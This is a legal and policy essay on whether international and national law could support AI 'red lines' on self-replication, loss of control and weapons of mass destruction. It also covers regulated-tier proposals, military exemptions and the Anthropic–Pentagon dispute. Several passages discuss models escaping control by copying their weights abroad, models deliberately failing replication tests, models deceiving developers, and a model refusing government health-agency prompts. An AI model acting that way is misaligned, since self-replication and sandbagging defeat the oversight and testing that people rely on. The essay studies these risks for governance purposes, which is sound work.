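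Applied to AI, this would oblige the United States or China to find out whether a new model can copy itself to foreign computers, and to supervise a developer whose model might do so. Tests such as RepliBench matter legally as well as technically, because a government that has seen worrying results could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Deliberately not testing would also be a poor defence, because governments have a duty to seek information.

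But the 2025 opinion is about the environment, and an AI model that spreads through data centres may do no environmental damage. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies international law, has addressed hazardous activities that are not themselves illegal. According to a United Nations note, it put the subject on its agenda in 1978 and finished in 2006 with principles on allocating losses. Its 2001 draft articles on prevention cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". A model that disabled a foreign power station might cause such harm, but one that only stole money and computing time probably would not.

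The rule from the Albanian case does not require physical damage, and Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that states "arguably" owe due diligence over AI agents developed and deployed on their territory. The qualifier is warranted because the norms governments wrote for cyberspace at the UN, which include one against knowingly letting others use their territory for wrongful acts, are voluntary. Governments would have had less reason to make them voluntary if they had all believed the duty already bound them online.

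It may also be unclear which state owes the duty. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any jurisdiction. Before a model escapes, the developer's home state is the obvious candidate. Afterwards, copies may be running on rented machines in 30 countries whose governments don't know they are there. For open-weight models the problem starts earlier, because a stranger in another country can download the model and set it loose. Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, sees autonomy as the feature that sets such technologies apart from ecological risks. An escaped model could move to new places on its own, whereas smoke from a smelter only drifts across a border.

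Even if states accepted that the duty covers AI, it would not amount to a red line. The duty requires reasonable efforts to stop harmful replication and lets the government choose them, while the red line the campaign gives as an example would forbid the system outright. A country that licensed a replicating model for research, kept it on isolated computers and inspected them every week might be meeting the duty.

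### Loss of control, the right to life and precaution

The duty of prevention also applies to loss of control, with the same weaknesses. Lawyers have tried to base a stronger duty on human rights. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

Druzin and his co-authors start from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects everyone from arbitrary deprivation of life. The committee that monitors the Covenant reads this as requiring governments to act against "reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats that never result in a death. It has considered dangers that rising seas would pose in 10 to 15 years. The European Court of Human Rights has set out more detailed duties in cases about hazards such as a waste site and a reservoir near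 people's homes. Governments have to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, whoever runs them. Druzin and his co-authors see no reason to treat a dangerous AI laboratory differently.

This seems right for risks that a government can foresee, such as an AI agent with access to a hospital's systems. It is less secure for extinction, because people disagree about whether AI poses that threat. In a policing case, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. An uncertain danger to everyone would probably fail that test.

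Druzin and colleagues therefore add the precautionary principle. In its best-known form, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They consider it a general principle of international law that has spread from the environment to public health and hazardous technology. Other authorities they cite are more cautious. In 1998, the World Trade Organization (WTO) appeal body stated that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation" outside environmental law, and in 2006 a WTO panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law.

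The ICJ took a middle position later in 2025. It listed precaution among the "guiding principles" for interpreting other rules, so precaution does not create a duty on its own. But the court agreed with an earlier ruling by the law of the sea tribunal that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". This suggests that a government could not ignore loss of control merely because scientists disagree about it. However, the climate standard was strict because decades of published science had "indisputably established" the risk. AI has no comparable body of evidence. The UN's new 40-expert scientific panel on AI could narrow that gap if governments trust it.

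Critics of AI regulation object that precaution has drawbacks too. One of them, John McGinnis, argues that rules against an extinction risk would delay benefits that are certain because of a speculative danger, and that regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and well-known critic of the precautionary principle, who nevertheless accepts a large margin of safety when a danger is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. This answers the objection to acting at all, but it doesn't show that a ban is the least burdensome effective measure. A requirement to keep models off critical networks might provide much of the same protection.

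The Beijing signatories' demand that developers demonstrate safety also raises a problem with the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues would like developers to carry it, but they concede that this reading of precaution lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the ICJ declined to reverse the burden in a dispute over pulp mills on a river between Argentina and Uruguay. States have sometimes reversed it by treaty. A 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic required governments that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste to report studies showing that it would be safe. A red line on loss of control would need a similar clause, or regulators would have to prove that a system was dangerous before they could stop it.

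Some recent AI laws come closer to the campaign's termination principle. The European Union's AI Act requires certain systems to have mechanisms for safely deactivating them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI obliges each member to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but the member can decide against both.

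### Which lines would add new law

The table sets out the nearest existing rules for each red line.

| Red line | Nearest existing rule | Whom the rule binds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | The two weapons conventions | Member states, which must control people and firms through their own laws | No standard for how much help an AI model may give |
| Weapons of mass destruction in private hands | Resolution 1540 | All UN members | No clear duty to treat AI models as controlled technology |
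| Self-replication | Duty to prevent transboundary harm | All states, under customary law | Uncertain for non-physical harm; requires diligence but forbids no system |
| Loss of control | The same duty, the right to life, and precaution as a guide | All states under customary law; the Covenant binds only its members | No agreed threshold; no general rule that people must be able to shut a system down |

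The objection that banning already illegal weapons is redundant applies in part to the red line on weapons of mass destruction. For nearly every government, a clause that only forbade using AI to make a biological weapon would add nothing, because making one is already illegal with any tool. Requirements to test AI before deployment and limit its assistance would be new. Governments could present them as a way of carrying out treaties they have already joined, which should make this the easiest of the three lines to negotiate.

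Red lines on self-replication and loss of control would need almost entirely new law. Existing duties cover some of the consequences, such as damage to a foreign power grid, but they do not prohibit a company from building a model that can copy itself or that people might be unable to stop. The objection that red lines would duplicate existing law therefore hardly applies to these two. The campaign's problem is instead that a reluctant government can truthfully say it has never accepted any such prohibition.

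Writing rules where few exist has some advantages. Negotiators on autonomous weapons have to worry that each new sentence will weaken an older duty, as they did over the deleted paragraph on manufacturing. A treaty on AI self-replication would have few older duties to weaken, and its drafters could add a sentence preserving the duty of prevention, which the ICJ found had continued to apply alongside the climate treaties.

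### Companies in peacetime

The comparison with weapons law fails for most of IHL, which governs armed conflict, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI models in peacetime and sell them for civilian use. Distinction and proportionality, for example, don't apply to a model that copies itself out of a company's data centre in peacetime. Human rights law would add little to a ban on autonomous weapons, because under the 1996 opinion the law of armed conflict determines whether a weapon used in war has taken life arbitrarily.

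The objection that the law governs only the conduct of warring parties is much less convincing against weapons law as a whole. States conduct Article 36 reviews of new weapons in peacetime, and the biological and chemical weapons conventions apply to private laboratories through national law. These conventions are the better precedent for AI red lines because they regulate research and production as well as battlefield conduct.

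The usual reply to the objection is that international law binds governments, and governments must regulate companies. The 2025 opinion strongly supports this reply. Several states had argued that they were not responsible for the emissions of private firms. The Court answered that a state commits the breach through its own failure to regulate, so a claimant does not have to attribute the firm's conduct to the state. This also partly answers Just Security's concern that nobody can attribute an AI agent's actions to a government, because the claimant could instead complain that the government let a company release the agent without adequate checks.

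Under this reply, companies still have no direct duty under international law. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights say that companies should avoid and address harm, but the principles are voluntary. A company's obligations therefore depend on the country where it operates, and it may be able to move to one with weaker rules. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons reduce this problem because nearly every country has joined them, whereas a treaty on AI self-replication with 60 members would leave most countries outside it.

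Enforcement is weaker still. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, so another country could not normally take them to court for neglecting their duty of prevention. China has signed but not ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and neither country lets individuals complain to the committee that monitors it. Druzin and colleagues hope that human rights litigation will force governments to regulate AI, as it has sometimes forced them to act on climate change. Such litigation might work in Europe, but most leading developers are elsewhere.

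The duty to co-operate does not require governments to agree on red lines either. In 2025 the ICJ held that states must make good-faith efforts towards collective action on the climate but need not conclude treaties. If a similar duty exists for AI, a government could meet it by sharing test results and joining talks. It could meet much of its duty of prevention without banning any system, by licensing developers, inspecting their security and restricting what their models can access.

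## Adding a regulated tier to AI prohibitions

A regulated tier for AI would consist of licences, inspections and limits on what a model can access. In the weapons talks, the regulated tier covers weapons that armed forces consider lawful and want to keep. The AI tier would cover models that have some of the abilities that worry the red-lines campaign but that companies want to keep building.

Very few published proposals extend the two-tier approach from weapons to AI, and published criticism of the idea is just as scarce. The 2024 Beijing statement comes closest, since its signatories wanted compulsory registration of large models alongside their five red lines. The best evidence comes from laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models), because legislators in Europe and the United States have already argued over most of what a second tier would contain.

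### What the tier would contain

Lawmakers largely agree on what to require of AI developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found four elements common to state and international rules: a written safety framework, publication of that framework, assessment of dangerous abilities, and measures to reduce the risk. Nearly all the rules also require developers to protect model weights.

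A regulator needs evaluations to know which rules apply to a model. A treaty would have to settle who runs the evaluations, how much access the testers get, and whether they also test models that a company uses only internally. Internal use matters a great deal for self-replication, because a model could escape before anyone sells it.

Incident reports would alert governments to failures that the tests missed. CSIS found that reporting deadlines vary, with 72 hours in New York's law and tiered schedules elsewhere. Even 72 hours may be too long for an escaped model, because other countries need the warning while there are still few copies to find.

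Securing a model's weights against thieves would also make it harder for the model to copy itself, since it cannot do so without them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte. If the group of servers running it could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, leaking the whole file would take 100 days, but the servers could still send customers more than a billion words of text a day. A company with thousands of such groups would also have to monitor their combined traffic.

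Shutdown arrangements need a technical means of stopping every copy of an AI system that its developer runs, and an official with the authority to order a shutdown. These would not stop a copy on a computer the developer doesn't control, so an agreement on self-replication would also need cloud companies to find and remove copies on request, including requests from abroad.

A licence is the most demanding requirement, because the developer has to wait for approval. A notification rule only requires the developer to inform the regulator before proceeding. Governments will accept notification much more readily, but it gives them little power to stop a developer unless they also have an emergency power.

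### A two-tier text on self-replication

A treaty could define self-replication as an AI system's transferring its own weights to another computer and starting a working copy there, without a person carrying out the steps. The main articles might then read roughly as follows:

1. No one may release or operate an AI system in order to have it copy itself to computers whose owners have not agreed.
2. No one may give an AI system that has completed a full replication test access to both its own weights and the open internet.
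3. Developers must test frontier models for replication before using them internally or releasing them, protect the weights, record where copies run, and be able to stop them all.
4. Developers and cloud companies must report any unauthorised copy to their government within 24 hours, and governments must warn one another.
5. Each state must make these rules binding on people and companies in its territory.

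The first two articles are the ban, and Articles 3 and 4 are the regulated tier. They would sort some typical activities like this:

| Activity | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A criminal sets a model loose to spread across other people's computers | Banned |
| A company lets a model that has completed the test browse the internet from the machines that hold its weights | Banned |
| A laboratory tests on sealed machines whether a model can copy itself | Allowed, with isolation, records and deletion of the copies |
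| A company's AI agent starts extra copies of itself on the company's own servers to meet demand | Allowed, with records and a working shutdown |
| A developer publishes the weights of a model that has failed the test | Allowed, after testing |
| An engineer copies a model to a backup server | Not self-replication, though the duty to protect weights applies |

Under this text, the Fudan experiments would count as regulated research. The campaign's wording, read literally, would have banned the models themselves. The narrower ban offers less protection, because companies could keep building models that can replicate themselves.

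Article 2 depends on the regulated tier because the ban covers only models that complete a test. Whoever designs the test decides how much the ban covers. If companies could choose a test that models rarely complete, or if models deliberately failed, Article 2 would apply to almost nothing. Article 2 would also in effect forbid publishing the weights of any model that completes the test, because anyone who downloads them can give the model internet access. Countries whose companies publish weights would surely object.

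Applying the duties only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in several American measures, would miss some of the models that matter. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. A model with 14 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixtieth of the threshold. Yet in the Fudan team's follow-up study, a model of that size copied itself to another device in one of ten attempts. An inexpensive standard test for smaller models would catch more such models than a computing threshold would.

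### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law with both tiers. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and building facial-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

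The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers have had to document them since 2 August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

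However, the two tiers cover different subjects. The bans are mostly about how people treat other people, while loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction fall in the regulated tier. No article bans a model for its capabilities. The Act therefore shows that legislators can combine bans with regulation, but not that regulation makes a ban on dangerous capabilities easier to pass. The Act also excludes military and national security uses.

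### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. The code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same model.

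Both states first considered a ban but enacted the regulated tier without it. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He had other objections to the bill, so the ban may not have caused the veto. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 contained a similar prohibition, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed it.

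The remaining provisions would miss many cases of self-replication. In the text published by the New York State Senate, loss of control of a model or unauthorised removal of its weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model copied itself to a hundred foreign servers without hurting anyone, the incident would not qualify on either ground. It might qualify under a separate clause if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

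### Bills in the US Congress

The FRONTIER Act, announced on 23 July with sponsors from both parties, is the most detailed federal bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It would make any loss of control over a frontier model a reportable incident, whether or not anyone was injured, but it does not define "loss of control" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Any unauthorised removal of a frontier model's weights would also be reportable.

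The bill places more duties on larger developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and disclose incidents. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue must also have a safety framework and an annual audit. Those with $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue must hire a government-licensed evaluator, who can examine their unredacted records at any time.

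FRONTIER contains no permanent ban. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. Violations can cost $10 million a day. Federal authorities could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through these orders.

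Other members of Congress have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to act, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). An older Senate bill comes closer to requiring a licence. It would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, even as open source, unless the developer took part in a federal evaluation programme, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

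Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies they evaluate, provided the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

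Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER. Evaluators would need no licence, and Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The judge would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model unblocked. Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions on security, failed containment and automated AI research.

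There is a reasonable case for involving a court, since an official could use an emergency power to punish a company he dislikes. But proving an imminent risk to a judge takes time, and there may be little time to act if a model is copying itself. FRONTIER handles this better by letting the Secretary act first and then justify the order at an expedited hearing. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies". After the criticism, it promised to revise the wording on state laws, which its head of federal affairs conceded was imprecise.

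The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes required safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and a targeted emergency power. Unlike FRONTIER, the act would let states adopt stronger rules.

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026:

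| Measure | Power to ban or stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans certain uses; the Commission can ask developers to restrict a model | In force in stages since 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | None after amendment | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| S. 2938 | No deployment without federal evaluation | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
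| FRONTIER Act | Temporary orders from the Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency orders from Homeland Security | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Court order | Not introduced; revision promised |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency power | Outline only, published in November 2026 |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed FRONTIER as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. That month, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

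### How a second tier could widen support

The main argument for a second tier is that governments could keep the uses of AI they value and gain common rules for them. A country whose hospitals and software companies depend on AI agents has little reason to accept a ban on every model that can copy itself. It might accept a ban on releasing such models from human control, especially if developers everywhere had to test their models and report escapes. Its own laws alone could not secure those test results and reports from foreign companies.

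Companies have also been readier to propose regulation than prohibition. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would codify recent and pending state laws. Anthropic's draft likewise consists mostly of requirements for evaluations and reports. This support would make it easier for the US government to accept similar duties in a treaty. But those duties may be weak, since each company is proposing rules that it would have to follow.

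A second tier could change how many states join an agreement. Suppose 100 states are negotiating on self-replication. Fifty have no leading AI developers and want strict limits on the states that do. They would reject a ban on deliberate release alone, because it would change nothing at the leading companies. Another 40 have growing AI industries and would accept regulation but not a ban on the ability to replicate. The remaining ten host nearly all the leading developers and refuse binding inspections or licences.

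| Proposed text | 50 states without developers | 40 with growing industries | 10 with leading developers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on any model able to copy itself | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | 50 |
| Ban on deliberate release | Refuse | Accept | Accept | 50 |
| Ban on deliberate release, with binding tests, inspections and licences | Accept | Accept | Refuse | 90 |
| Ban on deliberate release, with voluntary measures | Refuse | Accept | Accept | 50 |

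The binding second tier raises membership from 50 to 90 states but leaves out the ten where an escape is most likely to begin. Making the measures voluntary brings in those ten but loses the 50 that wanted real limits. Similarly, in the weapons talks, the second tier apparently helped several European governments accept some prohibitions but did not persuade the leading military powers to accept binding ones.

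The example treats the regulated tier as a single package, but negotiators could choose its duties separately. The ten states might refuse foreign inspectors but accept mandatory incident reports and a working shutdown mechanism, which their own legislators are already considering. If the 50 thought those two duties were worth having, all 100 could join. Support probably depends more on which duties the treaty includes than on whether it has a second tier.

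### How a second tier could weaken a ban

Every duty in a regulated tier gives governments and companies another thing to dispute. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft from which FRONTIER developed, drew objections from both industry and a safety group. NetChoice, a technology industry group, complained that the draft's audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws for three years, and the dispute over doing so has continued with the later bills.

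A treaty would raise its own version of each dispute. Governments would argue over whether Chinese inspectors may enter an American laboratory, who pays for the tests, and whether the rules are a minimum or a ceiling. A government that wanted no agreement could prolong the talks by raising technical questions. A ban on deliberately releasing self-replicating AI could avoid most of these problems, because it needs no licensing system and few governments would defend the practice.

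Some of these disputes would remain even without the second tier. A ban on giving certain models internet access requires someone to test the models, so negotiators would have to settle the same questions about access to the models and trade secrets. The objection about delay is therefore much stronger against adding licences to a ban on deliberate release than against adding tests to a ban that depends on their results.

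Regulation may also make risky development look acceptable. Under FRONTIER, evaluators would assess whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 billion in damage has an expected loss of $2 million, which the benefits of any commercially successful model could easily outweigh. The bill's emergency power does not depend on this comparison, but it applies only once the risk is imminent. A red line is meant to rule out such trade-offs in advance. A treaty that adopted this test for its regulated tier would let governments approve some models that campaigners want to forbid.

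Supporters of regulation could answer that companies are already building these models, and that an unregulated laboratory is hardly safer than a regulated one. This argument is convincing as long as governments can tighten the rules later. Hashim also criticised the Anthropic draft as too rigid, because only Congress could strengthen its rules. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. A treaty that fixed today's tests would also be too rigid, and treaties usually take longer to amend than statutes.

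The history of the state laws suggests another risk, that negotiators could keep the regulated tier and drop the ban. A regulated tier lets a government claim to have dealt with a problem without forbidding anything. Campaigners could reduce this risk by insisting that incident reports, shutdown duties and the ban on deliberate release take effect as soon as states join, and by leaving licences to a later protocol. The ten states in the example could then accept the ban without first agreeing to the inspections they oppose. The other 90 would have to accept that the strictest rules might never bind the leading developers.

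## National security exemptions

The main international texts on AI use national security exemptions to exclude armed forces and intelligence agencies from their scope. A government that dislikes inspections has no need to refuse a treaty that leaves these bodies out. Officials don't have to justify exempting a particular project, because the rules never applied to it.

### The wording of three exemptions

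| Text | What it leaves out | Limits on the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems on sale or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | The Act still covers other uses of the same system |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, Article 3 | Activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and all matters of national defence | Security activities must comply with international law and respect democratic institutions |
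| UN General Assembly resolution on AI governance, August 2025 | The military domain | None |

The EU clause, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. The word "exclusively" keeps the exemption fairly narrow, so if an army and a police force use the same surveillance software, the police still have to follow the Act.

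The European Commission's original proposal in 2021 exempted only military AI. National governments wanted a broader exemption, and Slovenia, which chaired their negotiations late that year, produced a compromise text that included one. ECNL (2022), a European non-profit that works on civil society law, objected that this text did not settle whether the Act would apply to a company that built a military system before any army had ordered one, or whether peacekeeping counted as a military activity. The final wording exempts military systems that companies build without an order.

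The Act's preamble justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. For military uses, it adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. This second argument is less persuasive because the talks in Geneva have not produced a treaty.

The exemption may also be wider than EU law allows. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the exemption contradicts earlier rulings by the EU's top court. The court held in 2020 that EU law still applies when a government orders phone companies to keep or hand over customers' data for national security. A future ruling could narrow the AI Act's exemption in the same way. The Act exempts national security but not public security, and the article points out that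 the two are hard to separate.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) has a looser exemption. It covers activities "related to" national security, which can include those where security is only one of several purposes. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the clause a blanket exemption. That is slightly too strong, because the clause is based on the understanding that security agencies will obey international law. But they already had to obey it, and the convention doesn't assign anyone to check that they do.

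The Council of Europe had little choice but to exempt defence from the treaty, because its 1949 founding statute puts defence outside its remit. The national security clause, by contrast, was a political concession. The negotiators included the United States and other non-European countries, and SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the treaty's exemptions as the usual ones needed to satisfy multiple nations.

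In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution creating a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, both limited to the non-military domain. A US-sponsored resolution of March 2024 had the same limit. Excluding military AI probably helped both resolutions pass without a vote, because governments that disagree about weapons can still discuss the use of AI in hospitals and schools. The Assembly deals with military AI separately, in its disarmament committee.

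### The gap between military and civilian rules

The talks on autonomous weapons have nearly the opposite scope. They address armed forces directly but leave out policing and most civilian development. The CCW applies in wars, including civil wars, but not to riots and similar disturbances. Rules under it could bind an army that sent a drone that hunts people into battle, but not a police force that used the same drone against protesters. They also would not cover a company that trained a general-purpose model, unless someone built the model into a weapon.

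A weapons treaty and a civilian AI treaty would leave a gap, because much military AI does not select targets. For example, if an intelligence agency built a program that copies itself through foreign networks in peacetime, the weapons treaty would probably not apply, and the civilian treaty would exempt the agency.

### A pathogen-design model in a government laboratory

Suppose the defence ministry of an EU country builds an AI model that can help design pathogens. Its scientists want to develop vaccines and detectors before an enemy attacks, and they run the model only on the ministry's own computers. Most of the instruments discussed so far would not restrict them:

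| Instrument | Does it apply to the model? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, because the purpose is exclusively defence |
| Council of Europe convention | No, because it excludes national defence |
| UN panel and dialogue | No, and neither can bind a government |
| GGE's rolling text | No, because the model does not select and attack targets |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | Only in part: the state must keep weapons and related materials from private groups |
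| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, but it permits protective research |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Only if the work involves toxins or other toxic chemicals, and it also permits protective research |

Moving the project to a civilian health institute might change little. The EU exemption depends on the purpose, so it could still apply. INNOQ's *Article 2* notes that the Act also has a separate exclusion for scientific research. The Council of Europe's convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This would change if the institute licensed the model to a vaccine company, because some uses would then be for neither security nor pure research.

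The ministry does have a legitimate need that a strict red line would ignore. In 2025 a commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic then worked with the government so the agency could use the model for its mission. If a treaty banned deploying a model that can "facilitate" the development of biological weapons, as in the campaign's example, that solution might be illegal. Governments with defensive programmes would certainly ask for an exception.

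### Prohibition by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows defensive work without exempting the military. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The same test applies to military and university laboratories. Permitted purposes include medicine, industry, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel.

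The test works partly because inspectors can measure what a state holds. A state may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, which include nerve agents, across all permitted purposes. It must declare the facilities that make them and open those facilities to inspection. A state that held 20 tonnes of sarin would be in breach even if it intended to use the sarin only for testing gas masks.

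Biological work is much harder to sort this way. Quantity is little help, because a lab can grow a large stock of a germ from a small sample. A scientist testing a vaccine may also need to create the strain it is meant to protect against. In the late 1990s the US Central Intelligence Agency built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it would spread its contents. The aim was defensive, but American officials disagreed about whether the project violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

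The problem is worse with an AI model, because its user's purpose can change from one query to the next and the model's weights would not reveal it. A purpose test for the ministry's model would have to rely on the conditions of use: a named facility, isolated computers, a list of authorised users, and a query log that an auditor could read.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Where the law exempts the military, a company can still write a prohibition into its contracts. Anthropic included two in its terms for the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 Anthropic allowed the department some uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. Its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous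 warfare.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter the model or switch it off after delivery.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded a contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that surveillance law predates what AI can now do with data about Americans. On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, or might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

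Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The department made the designation formal in early March under two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under the procurement law. She cited an email as evidence that the security concern was a pretext. The official who had written the risk assessment emailed Amodei the day after the designation and described the two sides as "very close" to a deal.

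The federal appeals court in Washington gave the department more latitude. In April it declined to suspend the designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned with sabotage and hostile states rather than a contractor openly enforcing its own terms, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its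 Pentagon case*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive.

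The full court's decision probably won't make the two limits binding on the Pentagon, whichever way it goes. Lin's ruling was a clear victory for Anthropic, but it left the department free to choose another supplier. OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February ban. Anthropic kept its prohibition, but by September the department that the prohibition was meant to restrain had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, Constantin reports.

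The government has also limited what the remaining suppliers can do. In June a presidential memo required companies to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that American forces depend on. A European company would have little more protection, since the AI Act does not apply to exclusively military systems, leaving it with only its contract to rely on.

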